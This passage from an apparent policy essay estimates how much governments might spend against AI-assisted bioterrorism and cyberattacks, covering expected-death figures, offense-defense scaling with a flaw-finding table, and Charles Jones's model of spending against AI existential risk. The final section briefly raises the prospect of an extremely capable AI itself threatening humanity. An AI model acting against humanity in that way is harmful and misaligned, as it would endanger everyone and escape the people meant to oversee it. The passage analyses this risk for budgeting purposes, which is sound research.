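The expert study's definition sets 100,000 deaths as a minimum, so the average epidemic that meets it would be deadlier. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the damage from epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. He thinks the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could both teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks. This increase of 0.85 percentage points happens to match the one in the first calculation, but he assumes much deadlier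 epidemics. He therefore gets about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, compared with $8.5 billion in the first calculation.

His range for the higher probability is 0.15% to 13%. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 6,000 additional deaths.

The worst epidemics could matter more than all the others together. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts long-term forecasts into yearly risks of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population. For the years before 2030, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of 0.04% a year, and those of the biosecurity experts, of whom there were only 14, imply 0.18%. One percent of humanity is about 80 million people, so even the lower risk means 32,000 expected deaths a year.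 By comparison, a 1.25% risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people means 1,250 expected deaths. A budget based on the smaller epidemic could therefore be far too low, but one based on the larger epidemic relies on probabilities too small to check.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. With the other starting inputs unchanged, that would raise the best budget from about $0.7 billion to $1.6 billion a year. Because the result might change the budget by about $900 million a year, the trial is worth repeating with current models even if it costs many millions.

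### When attackers and defenders both spend more

In the models so far, the attackers' resources are fixed and defenders choose a budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides invest more. Their function *F(A, D)* gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Doubling both investments can change who has the advantage, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

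In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and attacks through unknown software flaws, growth in investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. A small defensive budget leaves many gaps, and a richer attacker gets better at finding them. Once defenders can cover nearly everything, few gaps remain, however much the attacker spends. Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of cost. Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have closed it.

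A small calculation shows how this could work with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs just one that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker has one is:

$$1 - [1 - x(1-x)]^{10}$$

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
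|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 39% |
| 99% | 9% |

AI that helps both sides search for flaws could therefore make software more dangerous for some years and safer after that, but the later improvement depends on repairs. In Anthropic's project, maintainers had repaired 12% of reported flaws by November 2026. If defenders repaired only that share of the flaws they found, the attacker would almost certainly have a usable flaw even in the last row of the table. Paying for more searching without paying for repairs could keep the risk as high as it is in the middle rows.

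*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a broader version of this objection. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps defenders only if they invest, and an attacker who spends a little has the advantage over a target that spends nothing. A bank may reach the bottom of the table while a rural hospital stays near the middle, because the attacker can use AI that the hospital lacks the staff to use.

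The argument also complicates the rule about the next dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar prevents less loss than the one before, but half a border wall may be almost useless until someone builds the other half. A small addition to a limited defense could then look wasteful even though a large one would work. For such defenses, a government should compare complete programs, as Glennerster and colleagues do, instead of asking only how much loss one more dollar would prevent.

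Biology may not follow the same pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that the effect of growing investment varies widely between technologies, and that some, such as missiles, probably favor the attacker. It suggests that a very capable protein model may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study that found that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and describes how to shift the balance as an open problem. Vaccines that each cover one virus leave many gaps. Masks and clean indoor air protect against many airborne pathogens at once, so they seem a more promising way to reach the point where extra spending favors defense.

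*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether an overall verdict is worth seeking. The balance can refer to how much damage attacks do, how difficult they are, or how tempting they are, and the aim is to improve the defender's position whichever side is ahead. That is sensible advice for choosing technologies, but a budget office still needs to know roughly where it is on the curve, because the same $1 billion could do very little at one point and a lot at another.

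### Jones's model of existential risk

The largest spending figures come from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who studies the risk that AI could end human life. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending about 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considers, even when it gives no weight to future generations.

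Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At the same rate, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth about 13% of one year's GDP, or 0.7% a year over two decades, which supports large spending but less than 5%. This is only a rough check, because Americans did not choose all of the economic loss in 2020 and it did not remove all of the risk.

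The main unknown is again how effective the spending would be. The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire 1% risk. A program that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or about 0.5% of GDP a year over the same period.

Jones considers two dangers: that people could use AI to cause mass death, for example by designing a lethal virus that takes weeks to produce symptoms, and that an extremely capable AI could itself threaten humanity. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford article about this work, describes the spending as money for AI safety research. Some biodefense would also reduce the first danger, but Jones doesn't estimate what a vaccine factory, an air filter or a CISA adviser would achieve, or how to divide the money among them. One percent of US GDP, roughly $300 billion a year, is therefore an estimate of what reducing AI's existential risk could be worth and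 not a value for biodefense or cyber defense. It is about 27 times the President's 2023 request for all federal biodefense.
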